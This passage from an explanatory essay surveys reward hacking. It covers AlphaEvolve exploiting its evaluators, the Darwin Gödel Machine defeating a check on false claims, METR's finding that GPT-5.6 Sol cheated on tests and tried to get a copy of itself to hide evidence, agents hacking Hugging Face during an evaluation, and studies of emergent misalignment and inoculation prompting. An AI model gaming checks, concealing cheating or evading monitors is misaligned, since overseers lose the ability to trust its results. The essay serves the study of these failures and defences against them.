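C(ρ) ≤ C(ρ′) ≤ C(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ).

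The new evaluator draws a level line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 climbing to the right. The true curve can never rise above any of these lines, so the area beneath them all is never smaller than the true area. In the example, the line from the first graph reaches 3 × 1/12 = 0.25, the line from the second stays at 0.222, and the evaluator takes the lower figure. This estimate is too high, but the search can reduce it only by finding a real graph with fewer triangles. With this scoring, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

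The language model was prompted to produce lists of numbers without information about their purpose, so it could not have disregarded their intended meaning. A search that kept whatever lowered the area was enough to produce the exploit.

Razborov's theorem made the mistake obvious. On an unsolved problem, a score slightly better than what is actually possible could have been mistaken for a discovery, just as H59 might have gone unnoticed if its Worth had been 700.

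An unexpected result can also mean that the researchers are wrong. In another problem, Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all the other pairs, but it failed to rule out some of them. The researchers could not determine from the score alone whether the search, the evaluator or their own analysis was at fault. When they inspected the polynomials, they realised that they had overlooked a consequence of the condition that the roots add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

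The first problem the researchers attempted went worse. They let AlphaEvolve propose any mathematical function, and it always ended up with a very irregular one that got an impossibly high score by exploiting the evaluator's approximate method of calculating areas. If they tried again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width.

The evaluators for some later problems had safeguards built in. One task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. The evaluator divided the error in these distances by the square of the shortest side, so that a program could not gain by pushing corners almost together. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a program could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator counted only contacts inside a cube of fixed size.

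In one guessing game, AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identified hidden functions. A program earned 1,000 units for each correct answer. It lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point and 10 each time it questioned a cheap language model that had been given the function. The researchers had instructed this model never to reveal the function completely, but when a program phrased a question in a certain way, the model sometimes named the function while explaining whether it was periodic. The best programs then optimised how quickly they could get the model to do this. The researchers stopped the leak by limiting the model to "yes" or "no", but its answers were often wrong, especially on harder questions, so programs that played as intended got unreliable information.

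A program can also fall short of its maker's purpose without exploiting any error. For a problem about tiling an n-by-n grid, the researchers asked for a method that worked for every n but scored it only when n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares. The researchers tested one of them on other values of n, and it performed inconsistently.

Georgiev and colleagues reported on every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly, so their results are less selective than a collection of striking cases. But they describe the cheating through examples, so readers cannot tell how common it was. Exploits are also easier to catch in mathematics than in most fields, because anyone can check the final object without trusting the program that found it. In one problem, the researchers compared a fast but exploitable evaluator with a slower one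 that used exact fractions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs for the user's problem but does not edit its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that does. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on programming tasks instead.

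The agent consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model stays fixed, and only the code changes:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at the tasks and proposes a new feature.
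3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, and more if it looks strong. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in Python software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran one version in which the original agent made every modification, and another in which each new agent was built only from the latest one. Both did worse, which is good evidence that self-modification and the archive each contributed to the gains.

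The design assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. If an agent raised its score without getting better at coding, the system would still tend to choose it as a parent.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the system defeating a measure meant to detect false claims. A detector may report fewer false claims either because the agent makes fewer or because the detector misses more. If the detector reads output that the agent's own code produces, an ordinary edit to that code can hide a false claim. H59 similarly gained credit just through an ordinary list entry.

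| | H59 in EURISKO | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What was rated | Each heuristic's usefulness, including credit for conjectures | Each agent's success at coding tasks; separately, whether its claims were false |
| What the system could edit | Almost everything, including the lists of discoverers | The agent's own code, but not the archive or the choice of parents |
| What went wrong | A rule claimed credit for other rules' conjectures | The system defeated a check on false claims |
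| What exposed it or could expose it | A Worth of 999, which led Lenat to monitor the rule | A record that lets people trace each self-modification |

Zhang and colleagues kept part of their system out of the agents' reach from the beginning, while Lenat added his protected layer only after H59. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot select itself as the next parent, but the protected part that makes the selection could still use false information.

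The newer system should be easier to investigate because a person can compare a new agent's code with its parent's and read the proposal that led to the change. EURISKO also recorded creators and reasons, but Lenat did not publish those entries for H59. Reading every change is practical for 80 agents but would be much harder for 80,000.

The wording of the proposals may also help readers tell accidental changes from deliberate ones. A random edit could have produced H59, whereas a language model writes each change in response to a stated aim. If the aim was to make fewer false claims and the edit disabled the detector, readers could see the mismatch, but not whether the model had set out to deceive anyone.

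Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. Rating an agent by its descendants resembles EURISKO's practice of crediting a heuristic for the useful units it created, and would similarly depend on an accurate record of ancestry. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem, so a check before the work began would miss any tools the agent made later.

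*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a system called Hyperagents makes even the procedure for self-modification editable and has improved its performance in several fields. This is closer to Lenat's original plan for EURISKO. None of this shows that the newer systems have gamed their ratings, but Hyperagents gives a program access to more of the process that controls how it changes itself.

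### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time horizon

Outside evaluators also keep records of agents at work. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length here is the time a person would need. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the time horizon does not measure how long the agent can keep running.

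METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

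| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each length.

| Human time | Honest successes | Cheating attempts | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If cheating succeeds |
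|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 5 | 1 | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls below 50 per cent at task lengths of between 4 and 16 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is still 80 per cent on the longest tasks, so estimating the 50 per cent point requires extrapolating beyond the data. If the cheating attempts are discarded, that point lies between 16 and 64 hours, but only three runs of the longest tasks remain.

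METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. The 270-hour figure is well beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. The middle figure is not a sensible compromise, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The standard figure is too low if Sol could have honestly completed some of the tasks it cheated on, and too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

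The choice changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR turned to other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That conclusion is plausible but rests partly on OpenAI's own figures.

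METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so open. OpenAI's monitoring had caught cheating and concealment, which suggested that it would also catch more dangerous tendencies. This holds only if the more dangerous behaviour is no harder to detect. METR acknowledged that if future models misbehaved much less, it would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Ofria's digital organisms show why a clean record can mislead, since they passed his test by copying slowly only while it ran.

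### How far to trust the records

These records come from real work or from long, realistic tasks, and can include an agent's actions, messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR in August, found that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's scorer.

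Detailed records can be inaccurate. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An investigator who relies on a log needs to know whether the agent could write to it. EURISKO's lists of discoverers had the same problem, because the program could edit them.

Most of the evidence also comes from developers or depends on their cooperation. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and says it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

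Self-reported failures are still more believable than self-reported successes. Georgiev and colleagues had little to gain from inventing faults in their own evaluators. The greater risk is that developers find the failures that spoil their results but miss those that improve them, because they investigate impossible scores but may not question a score that is merely good.

Changes in monitoring can also distort a trend. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs involve cheating and a monitor catches 40 per cent of those 100, so the log shows 40 cases. A year later, 60 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, but a better monitor catches 90 per cent of them, so the log shows 54. Recorded cheating has risen by 35 per cent while actual cheating has fallen by 40 per cent.

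Even a complete log would not identify the cause without a comparison group. METR could compare Sol with other models on the same harness, but those models differ in many ways besides their tendency to cheat. Zhang and colleagues' two comparison versions help explain why coding scores improved, but score comparisons do not show what led the system to defeat the check on false claims.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations that would go further. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether an agent would have behaved even worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators would probably have to rerun the agents or their training under changed conditions to answer the last two questions. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take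 weeks or months.

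## Which precautions the evidence supports

A scoring rule that no search could exploit would make most other precautions unnecessary. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a rule can exist. They use "reward hacking" broadly, for any case in which pursuing a flawed proxy leads to poor results by the true standard.

### Whether a scoring rule can be safe in advance

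Their analysis compares policies. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and its value under a reward function is the total reward it can expect to collect. A true reward and a stand-in are *hackable* if they rank at least one pair of policies, A and B, in opposite orders:

true value of A < true value of B, but stand-in value of A > stand-in value of B.

If there is no such pair, raising the stand-in can never make the true result worse.

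In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Stand-in value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

A search that moves from cleaning two rooms to cleaning the attic raises the score and halves what the owner gets.

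Counting the bedroom as well solves this, as long as the robot never partly cleans a room. A higher score then means at least one more counted room is clean, and a difference in the kitchen can at most cancel that gain. Ignoring differences in value between rooms can also be harmless. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a stand-in that values them equally never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same stand-in wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

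This safety is fragile because a policy can also act randomly. Suppose the stand-in counts only the attic and bedroom. One robot always cleans only the bedroom, which is worth 1 by either measure. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, for a stand-in value of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. The two measures again disagree about which robot is better.

The main theorem generalises this. If policies can use any probabilities, a stand-in is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. The proof is short for programs that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two plans. Suppose no pair is reversed and neither reward gives all policies the same value. Then some plan is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Under each reward, any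 other policy has the same value as some mixture of these two plans. Suppose a policy's true value matches a mixture with a 40 per cent chance of the best plan, but its stand-in value matches one with a 60 per cent chance. The 50 per cent mixture is then truly better than this policy but scores lower, which is a reversed pair. To avoid this, every policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, which makes the two rankings identical.

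Considering only a finite list of policies helps, but limiting the choice to policies that score well or rarely act at random does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, some stand-in is unhackable without copying the true ranking or treating everything as equal. They do not show that a designer would think of it.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that does not depend on history. Its definition is also strict, as the paper acknowledges, because one reversed pair is enough to meet it, even if the difference is tiny or no search would ever reach it. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it does not predict that a given program will find a flaw or that the flaw will do much harm.

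*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding test, which compares the optimised policy with a base policy such as ordinary human driving. The stand-in reward must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it counts as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed went with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but optimising for speed gave worse results than human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that its method of correcting a reward avoids such a loss.

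A guarantee that a program will do no worse than before is more realistic than a guarantee that it will never do worse in any comparison. In Murphy's case, the natural base policy is his own play. Learnfun selected bytes because they rose while he played, but when playfun searched for further rises in Tetris, it completed no lines.

### A wrong measure and an altered one

Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking, since a reward could in principle penalise every kind of tampering. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward from gaming it, and one of their examples shows why the distinction is useful in practice.

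An agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for a diamond and for a rock, and by mistake they start out rewarding rocks. If the agent visits the user, the numbers change to the intended values. The agent can also flip them itself by standing on certain squares. What it does depends on how it judges its plans:

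| How the agent judges a plan | Best plan |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will actually receive | Set both numbers to +1 and collect rocks and diamonds |
| By its current reward function, allowing for how a change would alter its later actions | Avoid the user and the special squares, and collect rocks |
| By its current reward function, ignoring the effects of any change | Neither avoid the user nor touch the squares, and collect diamonds |
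| By its best estimate of what the user intends | Visit the user early, if the user is trustworthy, and collect diamonds |

Correct starting values would fix the agent that protects its mistaken reward function, but not the agent that judges plans by the rewards it will receive, because that agent could still flip the number for rocks and collect both. Stopping the agents from flipping the numbers would leave a mistaken reward for rocks in place until somebody corrected it. Correcting a misspecified reward requires better information about what the user wants, while preventing tampering requires limits on how the program can influence the reward.

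These designs make their own assumptions. One is that other agents don't react to an agent's reward function. If they do, the agent might change the function to persuade them that it will cooperate. An agent that estimates the user's intentions needs a good model of how the user's feedback relates to those intentions. It might also seek information by unwelcome means, such as forceful interrogation.

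The designs also apply only to agents that choose actions for their effects on reward, so they would not have helped if EURISKO produced H59 by random variation.

### Five precautions people tried

| Precaution | Failure it addresses | What happened | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the scorer out of reach | Changes to the formula or its records | Lenat added a protected layer but reported no test; AlphaEvolve could not edit its evaluators but still exploited them | Errors in the score and false information that the scorer accepts |
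| Forbidding an action | A known exploit | A penalty stopped hiders from running away, but seekers later learned to surf on boxes | Other exploits, and good uses of the forbidden action |
| Repairing the objective | A measure that departs from its purpose | Krcah's revised jumping score rewarded a toppling pole; the repaired triangle evaluator led to the correct curve | Faults that nobody has noticed |
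| Changing the game's rules | A loophole in a game or simulator | Organisers revised the Traveller rules, and EURISKO's next fleet won | Gaps in the new rules |
| Human review | Results that look wrong | Lenat investigated H59 because its Worth was 999 | Exploits with ordinary-looking scores |

The argument for preventing a program from altering its scorer rests more on logic than on results. The protection has to cover both the scoring formula and the records the scorer reads.

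Forbidding an action takes little effort and works best when the action has no legitimate use, but pausing did have one in Bubble Bobble. A ban also has to cover every way the program can produce the action. In playfun, these included random alterations that could turn Select into Start.

Of the two repaired objectives in the table, Krcah's new measure of jumping was one the search could also inflate. The repaired triangle evaluator used an upper bound, so its errors could only count against the program. This kind of repair protects against exploits that nobody has imagined, provided the bound is correct, but few tasks outside mathematics offer such a bound.

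Changing the rules can be the right remedy when the rules are at fault. Correcting a simulator's physics sacrifices nothing of value, but a contest organiser has a harder choice, because a ban on repairs, for example, takes an option away from every player.

Human review has uncovered serious faults, but we can't tell from these cases how many it misses. To measure that, someone would have to mix known exploits into a set of legitimate results and count how many the reviewers caught. Review also becomes less reliable as the search improves, since reviewers see more results that are unfamiliar but good.

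### Blocking one exploit at a time

The failures of bans and repairs suggest a more general argument, which Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose a program does X, and its maker adds a penalty to exclude X. The program may then choose X′, the most similar option that escapes the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from the explanatory website Arbital, gives three conditions under which this is likely to keep happening:

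1. The program searches for whatever meets some criterion, and the criterion that favoured X also favours options like it.
2. There are too many options like X for the maker to describe them all.
3. The program's criterion does not capture everything the maker cares about.

Under these conditions, banning a strategy leaves in place the program's reason for choosing it and some close substitutes. The program finds a substitute, the maker bans that too, and the problem returns whenever the program gains new options. In the article's example, a system meant to make people happy gives them heroin. If its makers forbid heroin, it is likely to find another drug or trick with much the same effect.

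The number of bans needed depends on how many variants of the exploit outscore the intended behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit scores 100 and the intended behaviour scores 60. If 30 variants of the exploit score between 61 and 99, the maker needs 31 bans before the intended behaviour scores highest, but one ban is enough if no variant scores above 60.

The article also describes cases in which the argument fails. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a program forbidden to play in the centre can't choose a square that is almost the centre instead. A chess program has an exact test for checkmate, so its makers don't have to keep patching its definition of a win.

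The 1982 Traveller fleet partly supports the argument. The organisers closed loopholes, but EURISKO's general heuristics survived, and a new search produced another winning fleet. The rules were complicated enough to meet the second condition. The third condition is met from the organisers' point of view, because EURISKO looked for ways to win, while the organisers also wanted a sensible game.

But the new fleet, mostly fast and unarmoured, was nearly the opposite of the old one. The second win supports the claim that patching particular loopholes leaves others open, but not that the search will move to the nearest one. Lenat also had a part in the design, so it is hard to treat the win as the program's own response to the new rules.

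Ofria's digital organisms are a closer match, because they got past his randomised test with a small variation on the strategy he had blocked.

H59 is a less direct test of the argument because Lenat's remedy was structural. If the protected layer covered the list of discoverers, it would have blocked every rule that tried to write there, whatever its name and however it worked. This addresses the second condition, because the maker no longer has to describe each substitute.

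This doesn't refute the argument, which is about trying to exclude bad behaviours one by one. Lenat's layer was untested, so it doesn't prove that structural remedies work.

If Playfun had been completely banned from pausing, it would probably have had no other way to avoid defeat in a Tetris position that was already lost, so it would have lost the game. That would have been closer to normal play but no more skilful, because the ban would not have taught the program to complete lines.

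### Training a model where cheating pays

A language model that learns one exploit may also become more likely to misbehave in other ways. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for the broader effect, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to act badly in unrelated situations.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks whose checks the models could fool. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to fool the checks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

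MacDiarmid and colleagues then used a method called inoculation prompting, in which they told models during training that the exploit was acceptable. These models still exploited the tasks, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model has learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character. Rewarding it for cheating strengthens that association, but rewarding it for something it is allowed to do does not necessarily do so.

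Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. They then placed the trained models in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. In one, the model was a trading assistant whose role would grow if one more human colleague committed a legal violation, and they checked whether it framed someone.

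Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, whereas models that had permission scored about the same as those that never learned to cheat. The permission included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." Training on a version of the tasks with the exploits fixed also avoided the increase in misalignment. Each condition had five training runs, so the difference does not depend on a single model.

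They also tried giving permission in advance, by training the model before reinforcement learning on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to defend this view, even in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents or permission. So the model's statements about cheating poorly predicted how training on cheating would change it.

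Other results are less consistent. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. In one set-up, they described the exploits and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to use the exploits under most training settings. Some also misbehaved more widely, but not consistently across models and tests.

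Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from permission, and some of their highest rates of misbehaviour occurred with it. Their evidence is weaker than Jose and Stastny's because the comparison used a single small model, one run for each wording, and a setting that later runs suggested might reduce wider misbehaviour anyway. Still, the benefit of permission may depend on the model and the training method.

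*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes another reproduction in open models, in which even seemingly harmless rewards could produce broader misalignment. That would make it harder to decide in advance which training tasks need the precaution.

Permission might also hide a problem instead of removing it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole almost every time when their training prompt contained a hint about passing the test, but almost stopped when the researchers removed the hint. This is a good result if nothing like the hint appears in use, but the models still have the behaviour and the hint still triggers it.

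Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for such cues and found that prompts worded like the permission could bring back misaligned behaviour, even if they had the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller when models trained on their own output or on examples that included reasoning, but it did not disappear. The experiments were small-scale and trained models to imitate examples, so they may overstate the problem for reinforcement learning.

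A model that does well on a standard test can still misbehave when the prompt format changes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful answers and 20 per cent insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of their standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3 per cent when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code. Further training on as many as 10,000 good examples did not reliably remove this kind of hidden behaviour in models trained on insecure code.

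Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed prompt used throughout training, even an arbitrary one, can tie what a model learns to that prompt. Part of the apparent benefit of a permission may therefore come from this effect rather than from the permission itself. The effect can also make useful training carry over less well. Comparing a permission with an irrelevant prompt would help to separate the two explanations.

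The evidence supports permitting a model to exploit loopholes as a way to limit the damage when trainers cannot close them all. Anthropic presents this as an alternative when better oversight is difficult or expensive. It does not strengthen the task's checks, so fixing the task is better when possible.

### Whether old toy programs still matter

Murphy's and Lenat's programs could not follow written instructions, so they have no equivalent of the training experiments. This supports the objection that we can learn little from such programs about systems that understand instructions. A person can ask a language model to play Tetris without defining good play as a list of bytes whose values rise.

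There is evidence for the objection. GPT-6 Astra stopped cheating at chess when the prompt reminded it to submit its own work. The nearest-unblocked-strategy article also accepts that a single instruction to avoid results of low value would be enough if the program's definition of "low value" matched its maker's. Language models can apply such phrases to cases their makers never listed, so the third condition of the argument is less certain to hold for them than it was for EURISKO.

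But a system that understands its maker's intention may still not act on it, because other influences, including its training, can determine what it does. Golechha and colleagues asked their models in plain English not to use the exploits, but training that rewarded the exploits taught the models to use them anyway. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its chess games despite the instruction "Don't cheat!"

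The old cases show simple ways in which a score can fail to measure what it was meant to measure, such as a frame counter that rises while nothing happens or a list that accepts false names. A locked scorer or an independent record guards against these failures whether or not the program understands anything. The cases don't show how often a modern model will cheat, whether it will obey a prohibition, or how one bad habit will affect the rest of its behaviour. Answering those questions requires experiments on the models themselves.

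### Known failures and unforeseen ones

Makers have fairly good options against an exploit they know about. They can close it, forbid it, or plant it in a test to see whether the program still uses it. Even permitting an exploit tends to work better when the permission is specific. Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that the most effective prompts for training on examples described the exact misbehaviour, which requires trainers to know in advance how the model will cheat. More general prompts have worked in reinforcement learning.

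Precautions against unforeseen failures need to work without anyone naming the exploit in advance. Skalse and colleagues conclude that makers must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. They also recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy under controlled conditions, then checking that policy separately before anyone relies on it. Yudkowsky favours a list of approved strategies over a growing list of forbidden ones. Georgiev and colleagues' idea of allowing only functions made of flat steps follows the same approach.

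An approved list excludes welcome surprises as well as harmful ones. It would probably have ruled out EURISKO's fleets and might have ruled out Mario's second bounce on a Goomba. It suits tasks where a bad surprise would do more harm than a good one would help.

A precaution that takes less work is to track a measure that the search doesn't optimize. In Tetris, this could be the number of completed lines, provided the maker kept it out of playfun's objectives. A count of zero would have revealed the failure long before the pause. In EURISKO, a separate log of which heuristics ran would have exposed the false credit given to H59. These checks work because the search doesn't reward programs for passing them, so they become less reliable if the maker starts selecting programs that pass.

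Researchers can approximate a test of a precaution against unforeseen failures by leaving one known kind of failure out of a detector's training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) did this with three kinds: flattering the user, padding answers to make them longer, and gaming programming tests. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors for flattery and padding scored 0.75–0.77 on each other's cases. When either the training or the test involved programming, scores fell to 0.55–0.62. Even so, a defence trained only on flattery reduced gaming of the programming tests from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent.
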